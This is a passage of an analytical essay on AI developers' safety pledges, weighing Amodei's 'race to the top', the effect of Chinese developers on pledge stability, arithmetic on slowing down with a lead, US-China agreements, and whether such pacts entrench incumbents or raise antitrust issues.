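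In his second essay, Amodei argues that a company can benefit from going first. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and says it works best when the leading company starts it. In the formula, losing recruits is a disadvantage of lacking a pledge, and it can raise a rival's threshold even before many other developers have returned to their pledges.

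The claim is plausible for practices that staff notice and that require little sacrifice. But Amodei offers only his own experience as evidence, and a rival that lost a few recruits would hardly give up months of progress to win them back. A leading company, unlike its followers, can also slow down for a while and still be ahead, which is the reasoning behind Appendix A of Anthropic's policy. Amodei concedes that a company has to help accelerate the field to lead it.

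### Developers outside the group

Even a complete agreement among American developers would leave out their Chinese rivals. In the six-developer example, suppose two more developers never make the pledge and the original six watch them as closely as they watch one another. Each of the six now has seven peers. If B, C, D, E and F all return while A stays out, each of the five sees three of its seven peers outside the pledge, a share of 0.43. This exceeds B and C's threshold of 0.3, so both leave again and the other three follow. Without the two extra developers, the same joint return was stable.

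Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies' lead over authoritarian countries, above all China. If they slow down more, he says, developers linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

If the lead is eight months and American companies advance at half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the gap closes by half a month each month and is gone after 16 months. The American companies make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain eight months for safety work. At three-quarters speed the lead lasts 32 months, but they still gain eight months. A slower pace uses up the lead sooner and doesn't increase the total time gained.

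The calculation assumes that Chinese developers advance independently of American ones. If they depend partly on copying American methods, they would slow down too, and the time gained would be longer. But a lead is hard to measure, and a company that overestimates its lead could lose it before noticing.

Sacks and others argued on 12 September that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was publicly having a similar change of heart. But Chinese companies can be brought into a pledge. Three signed the Seoul commitments, although METR counted no framework from any of them. In September Musk proposed that three or four leading Chinese companies join the large American ones in testing one another's models before release.

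ABC News reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The most feasible would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global body, would be harder. The hardest would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each country its deterrent, and argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. However, inspectors cannot count training methods as they can missiles, which are large objects. According to his second essay, the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which would fall far short of limiting either side.

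### Do such pacts protect the companies that write them?

Many sceptics think the leading companies want rules mainly to keep others out. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship "and functions like a moat", and regarded Anthropic's warnings about extinction as marketing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous and that regulation can change them. But Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

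The companies reply that they are asking for outside checks on themselves. In his second essay, Amodei calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic also says it has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. A company that wanted only to hinder its competitors would have little reason to let evaluators into its own offices. The reply answers Trent better than Karpf, because a company can be sincere about the danger and still favour rules that suit it.

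Whether a pact protects incumbents depends on its terms. Audits and evaluators cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If they cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. A pact can avoid most of this harm by exempting small companies, as the state laws do.

A limit on the rate of progress can preserve the leading developer's advantage, while a ceiling on capability lets followers catch up. Suppose that the leader's models score 10 on some measure of capability and a follower's score 8. If a speed limit allows each to advance by 1 a year, the leader stays 2 points ahead while the limit lasts. If they advance at the same pace towards a ceiling of 11, the leader reaches it after one year and the follower after three, and the lead disappears. The rate limits in Amodei's plan are therefore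 more open to the sceptics' charge than the ceilings OpenAI proposed, at least until the companies raise the ceiling, which the leader could press for on reaching it.

Agreements of this kind are suspect under competition law because rivals that jointly slow down their products may harm their customers. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Developers could adopt identical limits one at a time, much as some insurers kept their climate targets after leaving their alliance. But whoever went first would bear the losses that a joint agreement is meant to avoid.
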